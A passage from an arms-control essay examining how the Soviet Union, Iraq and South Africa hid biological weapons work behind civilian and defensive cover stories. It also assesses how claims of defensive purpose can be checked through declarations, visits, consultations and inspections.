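The civilian story was partly true. Leitenberg estimates that about 15 per cent of the institutes' work was really civilian, done so that they would have something to tell the local population. The Soviet Union also had a large biotechnology industry that made medicines, food supplements and proteins, so another microbiological institute did not stand out. The complex at Omutninsk, where more than ten thousand people lived and worked, looked like any other provincial factory town. Children played in part of the grounds, and the guards at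 the front gate wore no uniforms. Workers in the pesticide building complained about the university graduates who kept getting in their way, unaware that they were young officers practising for weapons work.

Individual officers also had cover identities. Alibek was a colonel, but he never wore his uniform and carried two internal passports, one of which identified him as a civilian employee of Biopreparat. The civilian cover also helped Biopreparat buy equipment, since a drug company would have bought much the same things. When Alibek helped set up a laboratory at another site in the late 1970s, he unpacked equipment from the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Czechoslovakia.

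Biopreparat used the defensive story for people who knew that an institute handled dangerous germs, or who wondered why they could not go inside. If a regional official asked about an institute, he would be told that its research was defensive and therefore secret. If an outsider discovered work on a dangerous virus, the prepared answer was that scientists were developing a vaccine. Biopreparat told staff with partial clearance that they were contributing to Problem 5. This was convincing because Problem 5 was a real defensive program, and some Biopreparat institutes did work for it.

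Officially, only people with a special "F" clearance knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of the 4,200 staff held this clearance. Many others may have guessed, and Domaradskij scoffed that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. Alibek recalls that when he was recruited in 1975, a visitor to his medical institute told him the job had "something to do with biological defense". He assumed at once that this was not the whole truth, but he accepted because he was 25 and flattered.

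The defensive story may therefore have served mainly to let people avoid discussing what they suspected, rather than to deceive them. Wendy Orent, who wrote Domaradskij's memoir with him, reports in *Return to Obolensk*, a book chapter published online by the bookseller Powell's, that he himself thought of his work as making "strains, not weapons". This resembles the distinction between research and development that the BWC's drafters left unclear, but it would not have helped him, since Article I covers agents as well as weapons.

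The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave staff who knew they were working on weapons a further justification. All the former scientists from secret weapons laboratories whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend briefings where KGB officers told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The officers never presented any evidence. At Omutninsk, a KGB officer told Alibek in a private talk of about five minutes that an international treaty banned biological weapons and that the United States had signed it too, but that "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek writes that no official raised an ethical question with him again in his remaining years in the programme.

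After giving Alibek a form that described the research as defensive, the officer argued that the Soviet Union could ignore the treaty because the United States was cheating. This argument did not rely on the protective exception, and even a real American violation would not have made the Soviet weapons lawful.

Few of Biopreparat's scientists could have checked this themselves. Scientists at the military institutes generally knew about the BWC, but many at Biopreparat later claimed that nobody had told them about it. The party newspaper *Pravda* reported the treaty's entry into force but did not print Article I or the duty in Article II to destroy existing weapons.

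Each institute had two KGB departments, which handled security, documents and communications. Even under Problem 5, officials gave each task a code name, such as "Lamp", and each microbe a number. Institute directors sometimes spent hours translating secret orders for their scientists, and later had to translate the results back into code. Most scientists who carried out these tasks never heard the name Problem 5.

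Controls on publication made it hard for outsiders to tell from Soviet scientists' papers what they were working on. Domaradskij says his team made a discovery about the genetics of the plague bacterium months before Western scientists announced it, but that he was not allowed to publish it. Scientists could publish some work on existing vaccines, but studies of new ones were secret. At the Gamaleya Institute in Moscow, which coordinated Problem 5, librarians kept more than 30 volumes of its reports under a Top Secret stamp, although some of the contents were already available in open journals. In the mid-1990s a former director asked to declassify parts of the collection, such as those on decontamination, but a general objected and the request was refused.

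### What people knew about Obolensk

Biopreparat built a research town at Obolensk, in the countryside south of Moscow. The site's official name, the Institute of Applied Microbiology, could also have described a civilian food laboratory. Like other secret institutes, it used a post office box number as its address. Under Biopreparat's usual rules, neighbours who asked about it would have been told that the scientists did civilian research.

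A local official who asked why a civilian institute needed so many guards would have been told that it did defensive research, which was partly true. Obolensk worked on defensive projects with the anti-plague institutes at Saratov and Rostov under Problem 5. Its staff could have described those projects honestly if they had been allowed to discuss them.

From 1983 to 1990, Obolensk also worked with the anti-plague institute at Volgograd on two animal diseases that people can catch. Volgograd supplied the bacteria and considerable expertise, and another Biopreparat institute, at Lyubuchany, studied how the body responds to them. This part of the project could have passed for vaccine research, but the project belonged to Ferment, and scientists at Obolensk turned the bacteria into weapon strains and began producing them on a small scale.

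A junior scientist at Obolensk might therefore have had colleagues at two anti-plague institutes, one helping with a lawful project and the other with an unlawful one. Without the F clearance, she would have found it hard to tell from her own experiments which project was lawful. Her managers could tell because they knew where the results went.

An outsider would have learned the most from Obolensk's small-scale production, because the quantities might well have exceeded what Article I allows. But nobody outside the Soviet Union had the right to visit and check them.

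### How much did the exception contribute?

The BWC's defensive exception may have made it easier for Soviet officials to hide Biopreparat's weapons work behind other research, but the practice did not originate with the exception. The Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons for more than 40 years when it signed the treaty, and its scientists had long done offensive and defensive work side by side, often in the same institutes. The government also used cover stories, known as legends, to hide secret work that had no connection with biology.

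Most of what an outsider could have seen of Biopreparat came under the treaty's allowance for peaceful purposes. Drug factories, pesticide plants and microbiology institutes were all lawful, and Article I set no limit on how many a country could have. The standby plants were a particular problem because, as long as they made only pesticides, they were hard to tell from other pesticide factories, whatever their owners planned to do with them in a war. Deleting the word "protective" from Article I would have changed none of this. The only sure remedy would have been to ban the civilian industry, which no government would have accepted.

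Biopreparat's handling of dangerous germs did not look like ordinary industry, and the allowance for protective purposes gave it a respectable explanation. Zilinskas lists this cover first among the ways the anti-plague system helped the weapons programme. But the Soviet Union would have had an anti-plague system under almost any treaty, because plague occurred naturally in parts of the country and cholera broke out in Uzbekistan in 1965. Even if Article I had not mentioned protection against weapons, the same institutes could have kept the same germs for ordinary public health.

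Inside Biopreparat, the claim that the work was defensive did not depend much on the BWC. The exceptions in Article I could not have reassured scientists who had never read it. They were more likely to respond to the idea that they were defending their country, which Soviet citizens had heard since childhood and which the government could have used without signing the treaty.

The Soviet Union relied on the exception more directly from 1987, when members began to exchange annual declarations. That year it named ten Ministry of Health sites, and Zilinskas treats the list as an official account of the defensive programme. One of them was the Volgograd institute, which was then helping Obolensk to develop weapons. The entry was partly true because Volgograd had done defensive work for years, which made it a better disguise than an invented institute would have been. But the enlarged programme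 was about 15 years old by 1987, and for most of that time Moscow had simply said that it had no biological weapons. In June 1975 its representative told the United Nations disarmament conference that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme.

The Soviet government also kept most of its defensive research secret, which Zilinskas finds ironic, since the treaty allowed it. Advertising this research would have been the obvious way to use the exception as cover. Soviet authors who wrote openly about defence against biological weapons almost always used Western sources to argue that the country needed it, and said little or nothing about Soviet research. One possible reason is that papers on Problem 5 might have led foreign readers to Ferment, because the two programmes shared institutes. But Soviet officials hardly needed a reason to keep research secret, and they also classified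 all work on cholera under Problem 4 because they did not want to admit that their country suffered from a disease they associated with poor countries.

This secrecy suggests a narrower criticism of the exception, that the BWC let members do protective work without telling anyone about it. This criticism seems to me better founded than the usual one. A Soviet official could tell a colleague or a foreign government that work was secret because it was defensive, without admitting any wrongdoing. Under Britain's early proposal for outside access to doubtful research, a state could still have done defensive research, but refusing access would itself have been a breach.

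No reading of Article I could have excused the rest of the programme. Alibek writes that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Even if he exaggerated several times over, vaccine research could not explain such amounts. The plant at Berdsk, in Siberia, was built as a reserve site for filling small bombs with bacteria, and paragraph 2 of Article I has no protective exception for bombs. Biopreparat had no good cover story for the stockpiles or the plant, so it relied on keeping them hidden. Leitenberg's first lesson therefore concerns the lack of verification, which allowed a state to cheat for 18 years, rather than the exception.

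A Politburo discussion in November 1986 offers some evidence of what Soviet leaders thought they could explain to foreign inspectors. The Politburo discussed the biological programme because the chemical weapons treaty then being negotiated was likely to bring inspectors to Soviet sites. It set an 18-month timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the lines for filling weapons, though the Ministry of Defence and Biopreparat repeatedly postponed this, into 1990. The advanced research continued. Leitenberg does not say why the Politburo spared it, and the military may simply have fought harder to keep it, but research was also the part of the programme that officials could most easily have presented to an inspector as defensive.

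## How the Soviet programme came to light and whether it is typical

Western governments knew little about the Soviet programme while it was growing. The Federation of American Scientists, drawing on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history, describes American intelligence on the programme as meagre and often dubious in the 1970s, and only a little better in the 1980s. An accident, several defectors and the collapse of the Soviet Union eventually exposed it. The order of events matters for judging the BWC's protective exception because Soviet officials relied on the exception most heavily with foreign governments after other explanations had failed.

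### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million in the Urals, according to *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* in The Moscow Times. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The lie was plausible because livestock catch anthrax naturally and people who eat infected animals can develop an intestinal form of the disease. It also drew attention away from Compound 19, a military site in the city that housed a biological institute.

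British and West German newspapers brought the story to international attention. American intelligence officers then looked again at satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring of 1979, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. The evidence suggested a serious accident at the compound but couldn't show what had escaped.

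American agencies disagreed about how much more they could conclude. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret paper from a White House file of March 1980. In it, most members of an interagency committee saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare programme at the site. They considered innocent explanations for the outbreak, including a badly run vaccine test or factory, and found none that fit. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks, but saw too little evidence that the site was producing them at the time. Its caution was reasonable, because an accident can show that a laboratory holds anthrax bacteria without showing how much it holds or why.

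The United States sent Moscow six or seven protests under Presidents Carter and Reagan. The Soviet foreign ministry answered that Washington was harming the Biological Weapons Convention and destroying détente. In April 1988, Soviet officials came to the National Academy of Sciences in Washington to present their claim that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak. Einsel (1988), in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*, told the deputy head of the CIA that the officials planned further meetings at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. Some well-informed Americans found the claim plausible, including Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later argued for a narrow reading of the CWC's law enforcement exception.

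Pathologists in Sverdlovsk had meanwhile saved tissue from the victims. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that foreign experts found the meat story was false once they were able to examine the tissue. Meselson went to the city with a team that mapped where the victims had been. The team's 1994 paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Tainted meat would hardly have produced that pattern, and the team concluded that an anthrax aerosol had escaped from the military site.

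The map, published 15 years after the leak, was good proof that it had happened, but could not show whether the spores came from a weapons plant or a defensive experiment. The victims' tissue could not show this either. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) published the genome of the bacteria in the tissue in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*. A genome can identify a strain, but a vaccine laboratory may use the same strain as a weapons plant.

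Soviet officials could therefore have blamed an accident during an army vaccine test. This would have explained the airborne spores, and the BWC allowed such research. They kept to the meat story, perhaps because admitting to a vaccine accident would have revealed that the army handled anthrax in the middle of a city and led foreigners to ask how much it had.

### Pasechnik and the protest of 1990

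Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected during a business trip to France in the autumn of 1989. Some accounts date this only to late in the year, but Alibek and Handelman place a November meeting a month after his defection, which points to October. They also say he was the first scientist to defect from Biopreparat.

Pasechnik told British officials that Biopreparat only appeared to be civilian, which satellite pictures could not have shown, and he could describe his own institute's weapons research in detail. He knew less about the rest of the programme. He had not worked on production, and Alibek expected much of what he could say about it to be hearsay. Even so, his information persuaded President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher to raise the matter with Gorbachev. Ten years of reports about Sverdlovsk had not led their governments to act at that level.

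The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 15 May 1990. Alibek remembers it being in late 1989, but the later date fits better with a memorandum describing the programme that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent to Gorbachev in May 1990. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev told the ambassadors that either their information was wrong, Gorbachev knew about the programme and had not told him, or neither he nor Gorbachev knew.

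Biopreparat wrote most of the formal reply. In it, the Soviet Union declared that it complied with every clause of the convention, conceded that some of its activities might look suspicious, and insisted that all its research on biological warfare agents was for defence. Alibek comments: "The treaty's ambiguous definition of biodefense work had given us an important loophole." When Alibek took the draft to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov said he knew that none of it was true, but signed it.

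This is the clearest evidence that Soviet officials deliberately used the protective exception to deceive other governments. It comes from one participant's memoir, published nine years later, but Russia has since admitted to an offensive programme, which confirms that the reply was false. When the officials used the exception this way, Pasechnik had already described part of the programme to the British.

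The American and British governments kept the dispute private. A former American official told Alibek that they had not wanted to weaken Gorbachev or endanger other arms control talks, and had expected that quiet pressure would end the programme. Alibek writes that Biopreparat used the two extra years to develop new weapons. Other BWC members had no chance to judge the Soviet reply for themselves.

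### Four institutes in January 1991

In its reply, the Soviet government also offered to negotiate visits to biological sites in both countries. Months of negotiations gave Biopreparat time to prepare. It had been expecting foreign inspectors since at least 1988, when it wrote a manual of answers for its staff to memorise. A special task force had the equivalent of $400,000 to make the work look civilian. It drew up blueprints for an imaginary biodefence plant, with government orders for the strictest safety measures, to explain why Soviet sites had so much high-containment space.

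The joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes.

| Institute | What the visitors found | How their hosts responded |
|---|---|---|
| Lyubuchany, near Moscow | Mainly theoretical and defensive work, with no suspicious germs on site | The director took up most of the first morning with a talk, followed by a large lunch |
| Obolensk, near Moscow | A chamber with dented and pitted walls, which suggested explosions | They cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, and blamed the dents on builders' hammers |
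| Vector, in Siberia | Very large fermenters, and technical staff who mentioned smallpox research | Senior officials contradicted the staff, and Alibek described the work on dangerous strains as defensive |
| Pasechnik's former institute, in Leningrad | A powerful milling machine and chambers for testing aerosols and explosions | They said that the machine ground salt and that the chambers were for agricultural projects |

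The story about hammers was a mistake. Staff were supposed to say they had used explosives to test aerosols for defence, which would have been much harder to refute. Alibek had also ordered the laboratories at Obolensk and Vector to be disinfected just before the visit, so the quarantine rules the hosts cited there had no medical purpose.

If the visitors had proved that Vector held smallpox, the defensive explanation would not have been enough. The World Health Organization had restricted Soviet stocks of the virus to one institute in Moscow, so keeping it at Vector, in Siberia, broke that rule whatever the purpose. Biopreparat had asked to move the Moscow stocks to Vector to create a plausible excuse, but the health ministry refused. Alibek feared that the visitors would bring monitors able to detect the virus's DNA, but they did not. When they asked to take samples, he said he had no instructions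 to allow it.

Chris Davis, who led the British group, told Alibek over dinner at Obolensk that he didn't believe any of what he had been told. Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the visitors had become suspicious but could prove nothing. Both assessments were fair. The visits supported what Pasechnik had told his debriefers about these sites, but the team left without samples or a reliable account of what each laboratory held, so it could not apply Article I's test of types and quantities. The Ministry of Defence had refused to open any of its own institutes.

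A Soviet team that included Alibek visited four American sites in December 1991. It found derelict filling lines, old storage bunkers and production equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. The claim was weak, since the United States had long acknowledged its former programme. The team could still make it because old equipment does not show what a government plans to do with it.

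### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russian president Boris Yeltsin privately admitted to the Americans and British that Soviet officials had lied to them. On 11 April 1992 he ordered the programme to end. Zilinskas records that he also publicly admitted that it had been offensive and had broken the BWC. In May he said that military work had caused the outbreak at Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional party chief when it happened.

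Moscow's admission came 13 years after the outbreak, about two and a half years after Pasechnik's defection and about 15 months after the first visits. Alibek left for the United States only in the autumn of 1992, so his evidence did not prompt the admission. He confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the visitors in 1991, and he knew far more than Pasechnik about Biopreparat as a whole.

President Yeltsin's admission that his own country had broken the treaty was stronger evidence than a defector's account, but he had little control over the people who had run the programme. He promised to dismiss several of its leaders but never did. Russia also did not fully disclose what the programme had made. The American and British governments protested again in August 1992, after another defector reported that the Leningrad institute was still not complying.

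Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement in Moscow in September 1992, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. Russia acknowledged past violations and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. In November a Russian commission held an inquiry at the Leningrad institute with American and British observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the commission then found no improper activity.

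In October 1993 and January 1994, American and British teams visited Biopreparat sites at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Obolensk, and a veterinary institute at Pokrov. At every site except Obolensk they found signs of work done after 1975, including test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines and large production areas in reinforced buildings. A vaccine manufacturer might need large fermenters, but it would struggle to justify space for filling weapons. These findings were probably the best physical evidence that foreigners obtained. The teams could not investigate much further because Russia defined each site by its legal owner, so a neighbouring building that belonged to another organisation would count as one of their four permitted sites.

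Russia insisted on visits in return, and its inspectors went to three American sites and a British company. Two of the American sites belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which feared for its commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The American pharmaceutical industry's anger contributed to the US rejection of the draft BWC inspection protocol in 2001.

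The talks then turned to military sites and stalled. Russian negotiators wanted detailed rules in place before any visit, as well as access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. The Russian foreign minister sent a final letter in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer. By then Russia had dismantled some equipment and converted some plants to other uses, partly because it was short of money, but no American or British team had inspected a military biological institute.

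Russia has since withdrawn the admission. Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, the official position became that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive programme and had done only the defensive research that the BWC permits. Biopreparat had written essentially the same thing in 1990. This position contradicts both Yeltsin and the joint statement that Russia signed in 1992, but with the military institutes and archives closed, other governments cannot make Russia produce the records that would settle the matter.

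### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. The UN Security Council then ordered it to disarm and sent inspectors with much greater powers than the teams in Russia had. Iraq first denied having a biological weapons programme. In August 1991 it told the inspectors that it had done research for defensive military purposes, and it presented al-Hakam, its main production plant, as an animal feed factory.

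The inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported many tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents as part of an offensive programme. It admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. The truth took more than four years to come out, even though Iraq had been defeated and was subject to some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted.

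Like the Soviet Union, Iraq used a civilian cover for its buildings and told foreigners that the research was defensive when a complete denial no longer worked.

South Africa joined the BWC in 1975, and its military began Project Coast in 1981. From the start, officers justified the project as defensive, arguing that South African troops fighting in Angola might face chemical weapons. Part of the project did involve protective equipment. The biological work took place at Roodeplaat Research Laboratories, a military front company. Scientists later testified that they had also prepared poisons and germs to kill individuals, in some cases by contaminating food, drink or cigarettes.

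The United States and Britain raised the project privately with the South African government in 1994, as apartheid was ending. In 1997 police arrested Wouter Basson, the army doctor who had led it, on drug charges and found trunks full of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated abuses under apartheid, heard the scientists' evidence in public the following year. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

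Project Coast was far smaller than Biopreparat, which in one way makes it a harder case for the protective exception. An assassin needs only a small amount of an agent, which could pass as material for vaccine research, so an inspector who checked only the quantities at Roodeplaat could have missed the offence.

### What a few exposed cases can support

Far more states say they work on defence than are known to have broken the conventions, and there is no public evidence that most of them make weapons. In 2025, 52 CWC members declared a protective programme or at least some protective measures, though some of these are little more than civil defence.

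The Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa all described weapons work as defensive, but that description isn't suspicious in itself. If 50 states had defence programmes and three of them also made weapons, all 50 would call their work defensive. Someone who knows only that a state makes this claim should still put the chance that it is making weapons at 6 per cent. To improve on that estimate, an outsider needs evidence that is more common among cheats than among honest states, such as a line for filling munitions or a false account of an outbreak.

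Nobody knows the real proportion, because only exposed programmes can be counted. If outsiders eventually uncover half of all secret programmes, three known cases suggest that about three more remain hidden. If they uncover only one in ten, about 27 remain hidden. It is impossible to tell from the known cases alone which estimate is closer.

They are also an unusual group. The Soviet Union collapsed, Iraq lost a war and South Africa's rulers gave up power, and these events helped outsiders learn what each government had hidden. A stable government whose scientists stayed at home might keep its secret much longer. Secrets may be harder to keep in a country with a free press and independent courts, so a lack of evidence against such a country is more reassuring. It is still only limited reassurance, because the Clear Vision bomblet tests began in 1997 and American reporters did not reveal them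 until 2001.

The three cases show that a government can join or sign the BWC, hide weapons work behind civilian or defensive explanations, and continue it for years. They are much weaker evidence that defensive research tends to grow into weapons work. The Soviet programme was offensive decades before the treaty existed, and Iraq offered its defensive explanation only when inspectors arrived. South Africa is the most likely example of this growth, but its officers may have wanted offensive weapons from the start.

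A state's history of deception is a better reason for suspicion than the existence of a defence programme, though it can also mislead. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, partly because they believed that it was again hiding biological weapons. Iraq's government had said that it had no such weapons, but few Western officials were inclined to believe it because it had lied in the early 1990s. American-led search teams found no biological weapons and no direct evidence that Iraq had planned a new biological programme after 1996.

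## How a claim of defensive purpose can be checked

Other states need to know what a defence programme's laboratories hold, make and test if they are to judge the programme on better evidence than the government's past conduct. BWC members can learn some of this from annual declarations and voluntary visits, and can raise doubts in consultations or at the Security Council. CWC members can also send inspectors.

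### Annual declarations

In 1991 BWC members added a form on national biodefence programmes to their annual declarations. The form covers each programme's aims, funding and contractors, and the size and staff of its facilities. Others can compare a government's honest answers with satellite pictures, scientific papers and its later declarations.

Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, report that 136 of 189 members submitted at least one declaration between 2020 and mid-2025, but only 60 submitted one every year and 35 had never submitted any. Governments seem to miss declarations mainly because they are short of staff and have difficulty collecting information from several ministries, so a missing declaration is poor evidence of a weapons programme. A government that is hiding a weapons programme has a good reason to submit declarations, as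 the Soviet Union did in 1987 when it listed the Volgograd institute.

The support unit in Geneva circulates the declarations but has no authority to check them. Outsiders can't check much either. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, the unit counted 113 declarations in its 2025 report. Of these, 74 were restricted, so scholars and journalists could read only 39.

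The officials who compile a declaration may not know everything their government is doing. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* reports that the White House official responsible for biological weapons issues had not known about two of the three secret American projects revealed in 2001. The United States also left three large chambers for studying airborne germs out of its declarations, two at the army's Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland and one at the Nevada Test Site. Defence programmes have legitimate uses for these chambers, such as testing detectors and filters, but by not declaring them, the United States lost the chance to explain them before others found out.

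### Visits by invitation

Some BWC members have invited foreign experts to look around their laboratories. Germany opened its armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich to such a group in 2016. Georgia did the same in 2018 at the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, an American-funded laboratory that Russia had accused of weapons work. The visitors reported that Georgia had been open with them and that they had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Russia had declined an invitation to take part and kept making the accusation.

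These visits can reassure governments that are open to reassurance, but they are much less useful for detecting violations, because the host chooses the site and date and can show visitors a laboratory that complies with the rules. The host still takes some risk by letting visitors talk to ordinary staff. In 1991, for example, technicians at Biopreparat's Vector facility mentioned smallpox to visitors.

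A trip to Cuba shows how little an informal visit may cover. In May 2002, after John Bolton had accused Cuba of offensive research, Fidel Castro said that its institutes were open to visitors. That October the Center for Defense Information, a private American group, spent three days visiting nine Cuban sites. Cuba had named eleven relevant institutes in its BWC documents, but the group saw only five of them, and it missed two of the four with high-containment laboratories. The group had said from the start that it was not carrying out an inspection, and its trip could not reasonably be used to decide whether Bolton's accusation was true.

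Leitenberg thinks that if American officials had asked to see a suspect military site, Cuba would probably have demanded to see an American one in return. He adds that the United States would certainly have refused.

### Consultations and complaints

Article V of the BWC commits members to consult one another about any problem that arises under the convention. They have held formal consultative meetings on only two accusations. The first, in 1997, concerned Cuba's claim that an American aircraft had spread *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, reports that Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the convention did not cover insects. The members who examined the claim reached no definite conclusion.

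Russia called for the second meeting in the summer of 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The Pentagon had paid for buildings and equipment at many of these laboratories, through a programme that grew out of 1990s efforts to secure Soviet weapons material. The United States and Ukraine replied that the laboratories monitored diseases in people and animals.

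Members met in Geneva in August and September 2022 and heard both sides, but reported no consensus on the outcome. Russia had not shown that any laboratory held agents of a type or in a quantity that public health work could not justify. But members decided by consensus, so Russia could block them from recording this conclusion.

Russia then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, and asked it to set up a commission of investigation. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained. The proposal received two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes. Bijl and colleagues note that other governments had accused Russia of using the convention to spread disinformation.

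The two procedures required Russia to set out its case and gave the accused a chance to answer. But neither allowed inspectors into a laboratory without the agreement of governments that had already taken sides. A well-founded complaint against Russia would also fail, because Russia could veto any investigation.

### Inspections under the chemical convention

An honest government can use the OPCW's routine inspections of Schedule 1 laboratories to support its claim of defensive purpose, and a government that misuses an inspected site risks being caught. But routine inspectors do not look for undeclared laboratories.

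Article IX of the CWC allows members to check a claim of defensive purpose through a challenge inspection. Any member may ask the OPCW to inspect any site, declared or undeclared, in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request it considers frivolous or abusive, by a three-quarters majority. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival in the country and must give the inspectors access to the site within 108 hours of that arrival.

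The accused state can still protect secrets under rules called managed access. Its staff may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers or limit inspectors to a few rooms that the inspectors pick at random. If the state keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

A challenge inspection should work well against a large secret arsenal. If an army claims that a depot holds smoke shells and another state suspects it holds nerve agent, inspectors can sample the contents, and the army would struggle to remove thousands of shells unseen in four days. An inspection should work less well against a laboratory with a few grams of agent. It would be weaker still in biology, where staff could destroy a small stock before the inspectors arrived and later grow more from a sample kept elsewhere.

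There are several possible reasons why no member had used this power by 2025. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knew in order to name the right site. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the accused state had moved the material, that state would have an official report in its favour. It could also respond by challenging one of the accuser's own defence laboratories. This caution is understandable, but a state that is cheating can anticipate it and conclude that nobody will call for an inspection.

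### The indicator lists of 1993

Inspectors in a suspect laboratory would need to know what to look for. In 1993 the US Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center listed about forty traits of a weapons site, under five headings ranging from funding to the handling of materials, and contrasted each with what one would expect at a legitimate facility. Leitenberg thinks the list distinguishes a weapons site quite well from a drug factory or other commercial plant.

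However, a military defence laboratory has little in common with a drug factory, and it would often look like a weapons site if checked against a selection of the American traits.

| Trait of a weapons site on the American list | Would a lawful defence laboratory share it? |
|---|---|
| Military funding and a high proportion of military staff | Yes, if the army runs it |
| High walls, guards and security clearances | Usually, if only to prevent theft |
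| Dangerous strains and no commercial products | Yes, because it tests defences and has nothing to sell |
| Filters, air pressure and showers that keep germs in | Yes, to protect staff and neighbours |
| Chambers for testing aerosols | Often, to test vaccines, masks or detectors |
| Raw materials that do not match the output | No, if it keeps honest records |
| Finished products in containers that are hard to identify | Not normally |
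| Equipment for filling weapons, or buildings for munitions | No |

The list has nine traits under safety, and a well-run defence laboratory could have all of them. An inspector who treated thorough decontamination as evidence of a weapons programme would find a laboratory that handled plague carelessly less suspicious than one that handled it safely.

Filling equipment, munitions buildings and unexplained raw materials are much better evidence, since a defence laboratory would rarely have an innocent reason for them. Unexplained supplies of nutrients helped to expose Iraq's programme. But even weapons equipment might not prove an offensive purpose. Battelle filled bomblets during Clear Vision, which American officials regarded as defensive.

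Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service published its own list of twelve signs of a biological weapons programme in 1993, the year after President Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet programme. The signs included training troops to use biological weapons, running secret military medical facilities, making more vaccine than peacetime required, and outbreaks of dangerous diseases in places where they were not typical. The sign about outbreaks fits the accident at Sverdlovsk, and Leitenberg observes that the list as a whole would always have identified the Soviet programme.

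A list of warning signs based on a programme as large as the Soviet Union's would be less help in finding one as small as South Africa's. It would also raise suspicions about many states that are preparing to defend themselves. A government that fears an attack may well stock more vaccine than it needs in peacetime, build high-containment laboratories and recruit specialists in protection.

A single sign proves little. Tight security, for example, is also found at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian public health agency that keeps germs from other parts of the world. Several signs together are stronger evidence, but it is easy to count the same fact more than once. Laboratories run by an army tend to have military funding, uniformed staff, guards and clearances, so an investigator who finds all four has learned little more than who runs the laboratory.

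Bijl and colleagues propose judging laboratories by how they are managed. They would score each one from 1 to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, where 4 is worst, and then average the scores. A laboratory with a high average might face a formal investigation. Inspectors could then act on dangerous practices without accusing anyone of making weapons. However, averaging could hide the most important warning. A disciplined weapons programme might score 1 on the first three measures but 4 on transparency because it refused all audits. Its average would be 1.75, which would make it look fairly safe.

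### A false alarm in Germany

In June 2001 the Sunshine Project, a campaign group in Germany, accused the German armed forces' medical laboratories of crossing from defensive into offensive research. Its most striking evidence was that a German military laboratory had a strain of tularaemia bacteria with an antibiotic-resistance gene. Past weapons programmes had studied tularaemia. The campaigners also objected to research on botulinum toxin, to vaccine work in general and to the laboratories' collections of dangerous germs.

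Leitenberg dismisses the complaints about vaccines and collections because any biodefence programme needs both. He takes the tularaemia complaint more seriously. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria could be useful in a weapon, and Soviet scientists had worked on such strains, so the campaigners had some reason to ask questions.

The German laboratory had received the bacteria from Sweden's defence research laboratory, a leading centre for work on tularaemia, with two antibiotic resistance genes already in them, and had added none itself. Scientists commonly use resistance genes as markers to pick out the bacteria that have taken up another gene they want to study. In this strain the other gene made a fluorescent protein, a common research tool. One of the markers was left over from earlier work and may no longer have functioned. Leitenberg adds that neither antibiotic is a preferred treatment for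 tularaemia.

The Sunshine Project later called the work basic research and wrote that an aggressive intention could "surely be excluded". It still wanted the army to destroy the bacteria and stop developing vaccines.

An inspector who tested only the bacteria would have found the resistance genes and might well have drawn the campaigners' conclusion. The records of the laboratory and its Swedish supplier were much more informative. Leitenberg's defence also depends on the Swedish laboratory's reputation, since he writes that nobody would suspect it of weapons work. If the strain had come from a Russian or Iranian military institute, the same genes and records would have convinced far fewer people.

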